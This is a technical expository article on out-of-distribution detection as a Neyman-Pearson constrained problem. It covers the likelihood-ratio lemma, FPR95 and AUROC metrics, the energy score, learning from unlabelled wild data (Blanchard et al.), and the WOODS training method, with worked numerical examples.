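# Out-of-distribution detection as a constrained problem: accepting as few outliers as possible within a fixed in-distribution error budget

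## The two errors of a detector and the Neyman-Pearson rule

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that it did not learn to handle. An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, even when the picture belongs to none of them. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a diagnostic system that misdiagnoses a patient whose disease was absent from its training data. They also cite IDx-DR, a device in clinical use and the first autonomous AI diagnostic system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which rejects images that contain anomalies or fall short of quality standards and leaves them to human experts.

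Inputs from the distribution the classifier was trained on are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from another distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers, usually because they belong to no known class. Engineers place a detector beside the classifier to tell the two apart. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, uses a detector that gives each input one score and rejects those scoring at or above a threshold. The classifier labels the rest.

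Such a detector can make two kinds of error. It can reject an ID input, and the false-rejection rate is the share of ID inputs it rejects. It can also accept an outlier, which the classifier then necessarily mislabels. The outlier-acceptance rate is the share of outliers it accepts. Raising the threshold reduces false rejections but lets in more outliers.

The term "false positive" is of little use here because it has opposite meanings in statistics and in OOD detection. Statisticians usually take "this input is normal" as the null hypothesis, so a false positive is a normal input that the test flags. Scott (2005) uses the term this way in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential OOD paper, instead treats ID images as the positive class, so a false positive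 is an outlier that the detector accepts as ID.

| Error | Neyman-Pearson literature | OOD papers with ID as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an ID input (false-rejection rate) | false positive, type I error | false negative |
| Accepting an outlier (outlier-acceptance rate) | false negative, type II error | false positive |

### The constrained problem and its solution

When ID inputs and outliers overlap, no detector can make both errors rare. The Neyman-Pearson approach gives one of them priority. The operator fixes an error budget α, the largest false-rejection rate allowed, and looks for the detector that lets through the fewest outliers within it:

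minimise the outlier-acceptance rate, subject to false-rejection rate ≤ α.

The budget limits how often the detector rejects ID inputs because whoever trained the classifier has plenty of ID data with which to measure that rate. Future outliers are unknown, so nobody can measure how often the detector will accept them or guarantee a limit on that error.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the problem in 1933 for the case where both distributions are known. Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs at x and q(x) the density of outliers. The likelihood ratio, L(x) = q(x)/p(x), is how many times more common an input is among outliers than among ID inputs. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, as given in *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013), the best detector rejects x when L(x) is above a cut-off C, accepts it when L(x) is below C, and rejects it with a fixed probability when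 L(x) equals C. The cut-off and the probability are chosen so that the false-rejection rate is exactly α.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let r\*(x) be the probability with which this detector rejects x, and r(x) the same probability for any rival that keeps within the budget. Consider the product

(r\*(x) − r(x)) × (q(x) − C·p(x)).

Where q(x) exceeds C·p(x), r\*(x) equals 1 and neither factor is negative. Where q(x) is less than C·p(x), r\*(x) equals 0 and neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral over all inputs. That integral equals the extra share of outliers that the ratio detector catches compared with the rival, minus C times the extra share of ID inputs that it rejects. The ratio detector rejects a share α of ID inputs and the rival rejects at most α, so the subtracted term is zero or more. The extra share of outliers caught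 must then also be zero or more, so no rival within the budget catches more outliers than the ratio detector.

Randomisation matters only when many inputs share the same ratio. Suppose that a detector observes only whether an image carries a certain watermark, which 3% of ID images and 60% of outliers have, and that the budget is 5%. Rejecting all marked images uses three percentage points of the budget, and rejecting all unmarked images as well would reject everything. Tong's formula for the probability of rejecting an input at a tie is (α − P(L > C)) / P(L = C), with both probabilities over ID inputs. Here it gives 0.02/0.97, so the detector rejects about 2.1% of unmarked images at random. This lowers the outlier-acceptance rate from 40% to 39.2%, but two identical images may receive different decisions. Scott's analysis assumes that ties do not occur, partly because randomised classifiers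 require "computationally implausible learning rules". The assumption makes very little difference where the likelihood ratio varies continuously.

### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that each input is reduced to a single number x, which follows the standard normal distribution N(0,1) for ID inputs and N(2,1) for outliers. The likelihood ratio is then exp(2x − 2). It rises with x, so a cut-off on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold t on x. The error budget determines t. A budget of 5%, for example, gives t = 1.645, because 5% of the standard normal distribution lies above that value. The detector accepts the outliers below t, which are a fraction Φ(t − 2) of all outliers, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

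| Error budget α | Threshold t | Cut-off C on the likelihood ratio | Outlier-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.8 | 24% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 14.2 | 63% |

No detector can achieve better results than these for this pair of distributions. The budget limits only false rejections. How many outliers the detector accepts depends on how much the distributions overlap, and here it accepts nearly two thirds of them at a budget of 1%.

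The trade-off curve, or receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots the share of outliers caught against the false-rejection rate for all thresholds. In the example, it starts in the lower left corner, where the detector rejects nothing. It rises steeply to 37% of outliers caught at a false-rejection rate of 1%, reaches 64% at 5% and 76% at 10%, then flattens towards the upper right corner, where the detector rejects everything. The curve for a detector that rejects at random is the straight diagonal between these corners.

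The slope of the best curve at each point equals the cut-off C. Near a budget of 1%, allowing one more percentage point of false rejections catches about 14 more points of outliers; near 10%, it catches fewer than two. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a physics paper, uses this to argue intuitively for the lemma: every detector's curve consists of small segments whose slopes are likelihood ratios, and the highest curve puts the steepest segments first. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) adds that the optimal curve is always concave and that no other decision rule reaches a point above it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reserves the name ROC curve for this optimal curve, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls the "Neyman-Pearson function". Practitioners, however,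 draw an ROC curve for any detector.

### A budget compared with prices and with total error

Classification usually has a different aim, namely to make as few errors as possible overall. If a share π of inputs are outliers, the total error is

(1 − π) × false-rejection rate + π × outlier-acceptance rate.

The detector that minimises this sum also thresholds the likelihood ratio, at C = (1 − π)/π. If a false rejection has weight a and an accepted outlier has weight b, the threshold becomes a(1 − π)/(bπ). The rule has the same form as in the Neyman-Pearson case, but it requires a value for π and, unless both errors are weighted equally, values for a and b.

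In the bell curve example, if half of all inputs are outliers, total error is lowest at a threshold of 1, where both error rates are 16%. If only 1% are outliers, the best threshold moves to 3.30 and the detector accepts 90% of them. Its total error is then about 0.95%, barely better than the 1% of a detector that accepts everything. In Tong's medical example, a detector misses half of all malignant tumours and still has a total error of about 1%, because only one tumour in a thousand is malignant.

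Weighting the two errors unequally can correct this. If outliers make up 1% of inputs, weighting an accepted outlier 99 times as heavily as a false rejection would bring the threshold back to 1. However, Tong considers such weights hard to assign in many applications, and the usual cost-benefit analysis morally inappropriate in medical diagnosis. Scott is mainly concerned about the class proportions, because training data often come from research hospitals, where the proportion of sick patients is unlikely to match that in the population. The problem is worse for a deployed OOD detector, since the share of outliers is unknown at the start and may change from month to month. A budget on false rejections can be set without knowing the error weights or the share of outliers.

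Fixing a budget still involves a value judgement. An operator who chooses 5% in the example gets the same detector as one whose costs and outlier share give a cut-off of 3.6, even if the first operator never considered costs. Most rejections can also be wrong under a small budget. With a 5% budget and 1,000 outliers among 100,000 inputs, the detector rejects 4,950 ID inputs and 639 outliers, so only about one in nine rejected inputs is an outlier.

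### Why the lemma is not a recipe

The lemma requires p and q, which are both unknown in practice. Tong's plug-in approach estimates the two densities from samples and puts the estimates into the ratio. This is reasonable when each input consists of a few measurements, but much harder for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR collections used in much OOD research, consists of 3,072 numbers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, observed that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, may assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

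The outlier density q is the greater obstacle, since there may be no outliers from which to estimate it. Detectors commonly ignore q and reject inputs where the ID density p is low. Tong objects that this is inappropriate if the outliers are far from uniformly distributed, and the bell-curve example supports the objection. At a budget of 5%, this detector rejects every input below -1.96 or above 1.96. It accepts 48% of the outliers, compared with 36% for the likelihood-ratio rule, because it uses half of its budget on the left-hand side, where there are almost no outliers.

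But the lemma's guarantee covers only the outliers described by q. If the outliers lie around −2 instead of 2, the likelihood-ratio rule "reject above 1.645" accepts more than 99.9% of them, while the two-sided rule still accepts 48%. A detector tuned to the wrong outliers can therefore do far worse than one that assumes nothing about them.

Much of the research therefore concerns substitutes for q. Hendrycks and colleagues train the detector on an auxiliary set of outliers, separate from those in the test, in the hope that what it learns carries over to the test outliers. Another line of work, which begins with the theory of learning from contaminated data, uses wild data, an unlabelled mix of ID inputs and outliers collected in deployment. Setting the threshold is a separate problem. It has to be chosen from a finite sample of ID inputs, and a detector that stays within the error budget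 on that sample may exceed it on new data.

### The energy score

Most OOD methods for neural networks avoid estimating densities and take their score from the classifier itself. A classifier with K classes produces K raw outputs f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for each input. The softmax function exponentiates these outputs and divides each by their sum, which yields K class probabilities. A standard baseline uses the largest of these probabilities and rejects inputs for which it is low. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead. In its simplest form it is

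E(x) = −log(exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x)).

The energy is low when at least one output is large, as is typical of ID inputs, and high when all outputs are small. Softmax probabilities lose this information because dividing by the sum removes the overall size of the outputs. For a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number, Liu and colleagues report largest softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

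The case for the energy score is mainly experimental. Liu and colleagues describe the energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs and argue that ordinary training lowers it for ID data, but the training loss alone cannot determine the energy. Adding the same number to all K outputs for an input lowers the energy by that number but leaves every class probability, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Even if the energy matched the density perfectly, it would supply p without q, and so would share the weakness of the two-sided rule above.

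### FPR95 and AUROC

The main measures in those experiments are FPR95 and AUROC. *In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR95 as the outlier-acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The Neyman-Pearson problem with a 5% budget minimises this rate, which is 36% for the bell curves. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. A random detector scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The bell curves give 92%, so a detector can have an AUROC above 90% and still accept over a third of outliers at a normal working threshold.

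For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 over six outlier collections of 51.04% with the softmax baseline and 33.01% with the energy score. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On one of the six collections, a set of texture images, the energy score improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but lowered AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. The two measures can rank detectors differently because AUROC averages over all false-rejection rates, including those that no operator would tolerate. FPR95 is therefore more relevant to a problem with a fixed budget.

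*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that FPR95 refers to two different metrics in the literature, depending on which class a paper counts as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues count outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. An operator cannot set that threshold without having the outliers. Both versions equal 36% for the two bell curves, but only because the curves are mirror images of each other. For one simulated detector, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues obtained 46% when they held one error at 5% and 80% when they held the other at 5%.

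Papers still disagree on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022) counted ID inputs as positive in its first version, and Zhang and colleagues reversed this in version 1.5. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts outliers as positive but still fixes the threshold at 95% of ID data. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive. Published FPR95 figures therefore have to be compared with care. For the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% and Liu and colleagues report 51.04%. They use different outlier collections, but more importantly, the first figure is the rate of false rejections and the second is the rate of accepted outliers.

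## Learning from contaminated data: semi-supervised novelty detection, 2010

The Neyman-Pearson lemma starts from two known densities, but an engineer has only samples. Suppose first that the engineer has labelled examples of both kinds, n₀ ID inputs and n₁ outliers. Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel proposed a learning rule for this case in 2002. Scott and Nowak (2004), in *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, call it Neyman-Pearson empirical risk minimisation and give it a tighter guarantee. The engineer chooses a set of candidate detectors, such as all linear ones, counts the errors of each on the samples, and solves

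minimise the measured outlier-acceptance rate, subject to measured false-rejection rate ≤ α + ε₀/2.

The slack ε₀/2 allows for sampling error. The best candidate may have a true false-rejection rate of exactly α but a slightly higher rate in the sample, and without the slack the rule would discard it.

Suppose the samples are large enough that, for every candidate, the measured false-rejection rate is within ε₀/2 of the true one and the measured outlier-acceptance rate is within ε₁/2. The chosen detector has a measured false-rejection rate of at most α + ε₀/2, so its true rate is at most α + ε₀. The best candidate within the budget also satisfies the relaxed constraint, so the chosen detector accepts no more of the sampled outliers than that candidate does. Each of the two measured rates may be off by ε₁/2, so the chosen detector's true outlier-acceptance rate is at most ε₁ above the best.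 With probability at least 1 − δ₀ − δ₁, therefore,

false-rejection rate ≤ α + ε₀ and outlier-acceptance rate ≤ best possible rate + ε₁.

For a finite set of N candidates, Scott and Nowak use εⱼ = √(2(log N + log(2/δⱼ))/nⱼ), where j is 0 for the ID sample and 1 for the outliers. For an infinite set, they use εⱼ = √(128(V log nⱼ + log(8/δⱼ))/nⱼ), where V is the set's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points that the candidates can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

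These bounds require a lot of data. In one of Scott and Nowak's examples, both tolerances are 0.2, both bounds must hold with 80% probability, and half of the examples are outliers. With 65,536 candidates, the rule needs 1,409 examples. With an infinite set of candidates of VC dimension 1, it needs 97,104, and the original bound of Cannon and colleagues would require 2,887,079. With a budget of 5%, a tolerance of 0.2 still permits a false-rejection rate of 25%. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 in the finite case would take about 282,000 ID inputs. The formulas cover the worst possible pair of distributions, so a real detector may do much better, but the guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes.

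Later work refined both halves of the guarantee. *Neyman-Pearson Classification, Convexity and Stochastic Constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) replaced the error count with a convex surrogate loss and, with high probability, kept the surrogate false-rejection error below the chosen level itself. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2024) showed that for most sets of candidate detectors, no learning rule can improve on the worst-case 1/√n₁ rate for accepted outliers by more than logarithmic factors. The exceptions include sets of nested detectors, such as all one-sided thresholds on a single score. For these, the excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/n₁, because a single outlier between two thresholds is enough to establish that the stricter one catches more.

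### Wild data in place of outliers

An operator who has just deployed a classifier usually has no labelled outliers. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) showed in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that unlabelled wild data can replace them. Scott and Blanchard (2009) had published a preliminary version of this result in *Novelty detection*. The learner has m ID inputs and n wild inputs, and an unknown share π of the wild inputs are outliers. The ID inputs among the wild data must follow the same distribution as the ID sample. Transfer methods from 2025 and 2026 relax this condition. Blanchard and colleagues assume almost nothing else about the two distributions, and they assume only that π is above zero.

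Let a be a detector's false-rejection rate and b its outlier-acceptance rate. The detector accepts a share 1 − a of the ID inputs and a share b of the outliers, so the share of wild data that it accepts is

A = (1 − π)(1 − a) + πb.

The operator can measure A without labels. Among detectors with the same a, the one that accepts the least wild data also accepts the fewest outliers. The learner can therefore treat the ID sample and the wild sample as two labelled classes and apply any Neyman-Pearson learning rule to them.

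The densities lead to the same conclusion. The density of wild data is w(x) = (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x). Dividing by the ID density p(x) gives

w(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π·L(x),

where L(x) is the likelihood ratio from the lemma. The wild-to-ID ratio rises in a straight line with L(x), so both ratios rank all inputs in the same order. In the bell-curve example, the best detector at a 5% budget rejects inputs where L(x) exceeds 3.6. If 10% of wild inputs are outliers, the corresponding cut-off on w(x)/p(x) is 0.9 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.26. Both cut-offs correspond to the threshold x = 1.645, which the operator can set from ID data alone, without knowing π.

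In this example, nine tenths of the class labelled "wild" are ID inputs. They do not bias the ranking, because they follow the same distribution as the ID sample and so add 0.9 to the ratio at every input.

Wild data can also reveal outliers in places where ID inputs are common. Suppose that ID inputs follow N(0,1) and the outliers cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a 5% budget, a detector that rejects inputs of low ID density rejects everything beyond ±1.96 and accepts practically every outlier. No single input near 0 looks abnormal, but with π = 0.1, wild inputs are 1.9 times as dense at 0 as ID inputs. The best detector therefore rejects the band between −0.063 and 0.063, which contains 5% of ID inputs and 47% of outliers.

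Blanchard and colleagues conclude that their method adapts to any outlier distribution, while a detector based on ID density alone is optimal only if the outliers are uniformly distributed wherever ID inputs occur. But like the lemma, the guarantee does not cover a new kind of outlier that appears after training.

### The cost of a small outlier share

Outliers make up only a fraction π of wild data, so even a large change in b barely moves A. With π = 0.1 and a = 0.05,

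A = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1b = 0.855 + 0.1b.

A detector that accepts 20% of outliers has A = 0.875, and one that accepts none has A = 0.855. An error of 0.01 in A corresponds to an error of 0.10 in b, half the difference between these two detectors.

Exceeding the budget makes matters worse, because additional false rejections also lower A. With a = 0.06, a detector that accepts 9% of outliers reaches A = 0.855, the same value as a detector with a = 0.05 that accepts none. Blanchard and colleagues combine the two effects in one bound. If a detector's false-rejection rate is at most α + ε, and its A is at most η above the lowest value possible within the budget, then

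b ≤ best possible b + (η + (1 − π)ε)/π.

With π = 0.1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the detector may accept 19 percentage points more outliers than the best one.

Estimating b from wild data takes far more inputs than estimating it from labelled outliers. Suppose an operator knows π and a exactly and wants to measure b, which is about 20%, with a standard error of one percentage point. With labelled outliers, 1,600 are enough. With wild data at π = 0.1, the standard error of A has to be 0.001, which requires about 110,000 inputs. At π = 0.01, the operator needs about 5.4 million.

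For a candidate set of VC dimension V, Blanchard and colleagues show that the excess in b is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/π) × (√((V log n + log(1/δ))/n) + √((V log m + log(1/δ))/m)).

The excess of a over α has a similar bound without the factor 1/π. The printed bound uses the size of the wild sample, apparently by mistake, since only the ID sample provides information about a, and the proof relies on a theorem of Scott and Nowak that uses the ID sample size. For any fixed π above zero, the detector approaches the best in its set as both samples grow.

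A small π hurts precision less. The share of accepted inputs that are ID and the share of rejected inputs that are outliers both converge without the factor 1/π. The factor is instead one divided by the share of wild data that the best detector accepts, in the first case, or rejects, in the second. At π = 0.1 and α = 0.05, these factors are at most about 1.2 and 22. High precision on accepted inputs is easy to reach when outliers are rare, since at π = 0.01 a detector that accepts everything already has a precision of 99%.

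### Why the detector spends its whole budget

Every additional percentage point of ID inputs that a detector rejects lowers A by 1 − π points, whether or not rejecting them helps catch outliers. The original objective, b, has no such penalty.

The difference is clearest when outliers are perfectly separable from ID inputs. A detector with a = 0 and b = 0 then makes no errors. At π = 0.1 it accepts 90% of wild data, so A = 0.9. A second detector rejects every outlier and 5% of ID inputs, so its A is 0.855. The two are equally good solutions to the original problem, since both have b = 0 and stay within the budget, but the second is better in the wild-data problem because its A is lower. Even a detector with a = 0.05 and b = 0.44 scores better than the perfect one in the wild-data problem, because its A is 0.899.

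Blanchard and colleagues include this in their main theorem. If the candidate set contains an optimal detector that uses the budget exactly, a detector solves the wild-data problem if and only if it has the lowest possible b and its false-rejection rate equals α. The budget is an upper limit in the original problem, but here it becomes a target. An operator who allows 5% as a precaution will therefore have 5% of in-distribution inputs rejected, which is 4,500 unnecessary rejections among 100,000 wild inputs with 10,000 separable outliers.

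A cut-off below 1 on the wild-to-ID ratio can serve as a warning that the last inputs to be rejected are more common among ID data than among outliers. This is because, by the formula above, w(x)/p(x) is below 1 exactly where L(x) is below 1. In the separable example the cut-off would be 0.9, and the operator could reduce the budget without accepting any more outliers.

### When the data determine π

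The method does not use the value of π, which is an advantage because even unlimited ID and wild data may not determine it. Suppose an operator knew p and w exactly. If 10% of wild inputs are outliers with density q, then w is equally consistent with 20% being outliers whose density is an equal mixture of q and p. It is even consistent with every wild input being an outlier, with w itself as the outlier density.

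To remove the ambiguity, Blanchard and colleagues define a proper novelty distribution as one that contains no share of the ID distribution, meaning that nobody can write it as a mixture of p and something else. If w differs from p, exactly one description of the wild data meets this condition, and it has the smallest outlier share. When both distributions have densities, this share is

π\* = 1 − (lowest value of w(x)/p(x)),

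where the lowest value ignores inputs that have probability zero under p.

In the example with two bell curves, L(x) approaches zero far to the left, so the lowest wild-to-ID ratio is 0.9 and π\* equals the true share of 0.1. If the outliers instead follow a wider bell curve around the same centre, with a standard deviation of 2, their density is at least half that of ID inputs everywhere. The lowest ratio is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and π\* is 0.05, half the true share, because half of the outliers are statistically indistinguishable from ID inputs.

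The choice between descriptions changes which inputs count as outliers, and therefore the value of b, but not the detector that minimises b. In the second example, the likelihood ratio for the proper novelties is 2L(x) − 1, which ranks inputs in the same order as L(x). Earlier methods for learning from one labelled class and an unlabelled mixture often used the probability that an input belongs to each class, so they needed π or an estimate of it.

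An operator may still want to know how many outliers there are. Since πb cannot be negative, the identity for A gives the lower bound

π ≥ 1 − A/(1 − a).

If a detector rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs (a = 0.05) and accepts 87.5% of wild inputs (A = 0.875), at least 7.9% of the wild inputs are outliers. To allow for sampling error, Blanchard and colleagues add margins of error to the two measured rates before computing the bound. If the bound is still above zero, the operator can conclude with the chosen confidence that the wild data contain outliers. The bound also limits the share of wild rejections that are wrong, (1 − π)a/(1 − A), where π is the proportion of outliers in the wild data. In this example, that share is at most 37%, and it is 36% if π is 0.1.

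Blanchard and colleagues prove that no upper confidence limit on π can be both informative and valid for all distributions, unless there are only finitely many possible inputs. If we remove from the ID distribution a region so rare that a sample will probably contain nothing from it, what remains is a proper novelty distribution by definition, but samples from it look just like ID data. An operator who finds no evidence of outliers therefore hasn't proved that there are none. The lower bound converges to π\* as the samples grow, if the candidate sets become rich enough, but no rate of convergence holds for all distributions.

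### Wild data without outliers

If π is zero, the wild data follow the same distribution as the ID data, so a classifier trained to separate the two samples does no better than chance.

Blanchard and colleagues handle this case by mixing a small proportion of artificial points into the wild data, drawn uniformly from a region that contains all ID inputs. If the wild data contains no real outliers, only the artificial points distinguish the two samples, so the detector learns to reject inputs of low ID density. If it does contain real outliers, they outnumber the artificial points in a large enough sample and determine what the detector rejects.

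The proportion of artificial points, pₙ, has to shrink as the sample grows. It should shrink slowly when π = 0, because the bound on the excess error then contains the factor 1/pₙ, but quickly when π is above zero, because the bound then contains an extra term of roughly pₙ/π. The theory gives no rule for balancing the two.

Uniform points are also a poor stand-in for outliers among images, since almost all of them look like noise. In *Novelty Detection with GAN*, Kliger and Fleishman (2018) consider uniform sampling inefficient in very high dimensions, so they train a generator to produce the mixture instead. The training loss encourages the generator to produce some points that resemble ID data and others in the sparse regions around that data. By the mixture identity, a classifier that separates real ID data from this mixture would be the optimal detector if the generated outliers followed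 the distribution of the real ones. Kliger and Fleishman acknowledge that nobody can build such a generator without some knowledge of the real outliers, so the optimality does not hold in practice.

### Comparison with detectors that use ID data alone

Blanchard and colleagues tested the idea on 18 standard data sets for two-class classification, with between 2 and 300 features per input. One class served as ID data and the other as outliers. They estimated densities by placing a small Gaussian bump on each data point, rather than using empirical risk minimisation, which they describe as computationally infeasible, with bounds that tend to be too loose to be effective. The ID-only detector thresholded the estimated ID density, and the wild-data detector thresholded the ratio of the two estimates. Three hybrid detectors added uniformly distributed points, numbering 100%, 50% or 10% of the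 wild sample. They ranked the five detectors by AUROC on each data set, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and averaged each detector's ranks across the data sets.

| Outlier share π | ID only | Wild data | Hybrid, 100% | Hybrid, 50% | Hybrid, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.28 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.28 | 3.06 |
| 0 | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 3.11 |

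Two average ranks must differ by more than 1.30 to be significantly different at the 10% level. The plain wild-data detector is significantly better than the ID-only detector when half of the wild data are outliers (π = 0.5), and significantly worse when none are. When 10% or 20% are outliers, it has the worst average rank of the five detectors but is not significantly worse than the ID-only detector. It has a higher AUROC than the ID-only detector on 14 of the 18 data sets at π = 0.5, on 8 at π = 0.2 and on 7 at π = 0.1.

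These results are less favourable than the theory, under which the detector is the best possible for any π above zero, given large samples. The samples here were small. At π = 0.1, the wild samples for the smallest data sets contained fewer than ten outliers. On the thyroid data, which have 5 features, the ID-only detector scored 0.985 at every π, while the wild-data detector fell from 0.966 at π = 0.5 to 0.786 at π = 0.1. In a second set of experiments, the learner had twice as much wild data and was tested on that same data. The wild-data detector generally did better there, but still had the worst average rank at π = 0.1 and π = 0.2.

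Wild data helped most where the ID-only detector failed. On the ionosphere data, with 34 features, that detector had an AUROC of 0.256, so it usually scored ID inputs as more anomalous than outliers. The wild-data detector reached 0.926 at π = 0.5 and 0.618 at π = 0.1. On the splice data, with 60 features, the corresponding figures were 0.415, 0.935 and 0.630. All seven data sets on which wild data helped at π = 0.1 have at least 20 features. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the assumption of uniform outliers breaks down as the number of features grows. Poor density estimates in high dimensions could also be the cause, but a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ID data without estimating their density, performed very similarly to the ID-only detector in several settings.

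The experiments compare the detectors by AUROC, so they don't test them at a fixed error budget. Blanchard and colleagues chose AUROC for brevity and note that error rates at several values of α would have been closer to their theory. Their density estimates also would not scale to photographs. WOODS (2022) handles photographs by training a neural network on the same kind of mixture.

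## WOODS, 2022: a budget for rejections and a bound on classification loss

Blanchard and colleagues trained only a detector. A deployed image classifier also has to label the inputs it accepts, and with the energy score one neural network can do both. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, trained such a network on wild data. Their method, WOODS (short for "Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision"), starts from an existing classifier and continues to train it on the problem

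minimise the share of wild data accepted, subject to false-rejection rate ≤ α and classification loss on ID data ≤ τ.

Wild data stand in for outliers, as in Blanchard and colleagues' method. The bound τ on the classification loss is new.

### Why a shared network needs the second constraint

The energy depends on the class outputs only through the sum of their exponentials, so swapping a network's outputs for "bird" and "truck" can change its predicted label but not its energy. The detection part of the problem therefore doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. A CIFAR-10 network could produce a large "bird" output for every ID image and small outputs for every outlier. It would detect outliers perfectly but label every ID image a bird, which is correct only 10% of the time.

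In principle, a flexible enough network could combine any classifier with any detector, because the energy can change while the class probabilities stay the same. But real networks compute all their outputs from shared features, so raising the energy of wild images, nine tenths of which are ID at π = 0.1, can damage the features that separate the classes.

Tightening either bound leaves fewer networks to choose from, so the lowest achievable outlier-acceptance rate can only rise or stay the same. If τ is below the lowest loss the network can reach, the problem has no solution. If τ is very loose, it has no effect. With 100 classes, for example, a network that gives every class a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, so it satisfies any τ above that.

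Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 0.05 and τ to twice the loss of the classifier they started from. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When the network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 50%, so the loss on that input is at least 0.69, and the error rate can be at most τ/0.69. If the original classifier had a loss of 0.1, τ would be 0.2 and would guarantee only that the error rate stays below 29%. Accuracy may well fall by much less, since the loss can also double when correct predictions become less confident.

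Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, handles the same trade-off with a fixed weight λ:

minimise classification loss + λ × outlier loss.

The outlier loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. How much a given λ reduces accuracy is known only after training, whereas τ sets a limit on the classification loss in advance. Outlier exposure also assumes a clean set of outliers. If wild data replace that set, the network is trained to label ID images confidently when they come from the ID sample but to give every class equal probability when they come from the wild sample. With 100 classes, π = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the total loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class of an unmistakable ID image a probability of only 69%.

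### From error counts to sigmoid losses

WOODS rejects an input when its energy is above zero. This threshold doesn't suit an ordinary classifier. In Liu and colleagues' example, the ID image and the outlier both had energies far below zero, so the detector would accept both. Energy is positive only when the exponentials of all outputs add up to less than 1. With 100 equal outputs, each has to be below −4.6. Training has to push the outputs for outliers down to this level while keeping at least one output high for ID inputs.

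Gradient-based training cannot use error counts, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every count unchanged. Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace them with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With m ID inputs x₁, …, x_m and n wild inputs z₁, …, z_n, the problem becomes

minimise (1/n) Σ σ(−w·E(zᵢ)),

subject to (1/m) Σ σ(w·E(xⱼ)) ≤ α and mean classification loss ≤ τ.

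The network learns the slope w along with its weights. At w = 1, an ID input adds 0.05 to the sum in the first constraint if its energy is −3, 0.5 if its energy is 0, and 0.95 if its energy is 3. A larger w brings the sum closer to a count of rejected ID inputs, but it also makes the gradient vanish except for inputs near the threshold.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues print this formula with the opposite signs. With a positive w, training on their version would push the energy of wild data down, which contradicts their rule that high energy means rejection. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) gives the form above and extends WOODS with a safety margin, which is set to zero here.

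Unlike most other smooth losses, the sigmoid satisfies σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. An input's acceptance loss, σ(−w·E), and its rejection loss, σ(w·E), therefore add up to 1, just as acceptance and rejection rates do. The mixture identity then holds for mean losses as it does for error rates, so wild data can replace outliers in the smooth problem too.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Proposition 3.1 extends Blanchard and colleagues' theorem to this smooth problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained network satisfies

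- mean acceptance loss on outliers ≤ lowest possible + c₁(ε_m + ε_n)/π,
- mean rejection loss on ID inputs ≤ α + c₂ε_m,
- classification loss ≤ τ + c₃ε_m,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants that do not depend on the data. As before, a small outlier share weakens only the bound for outliers.

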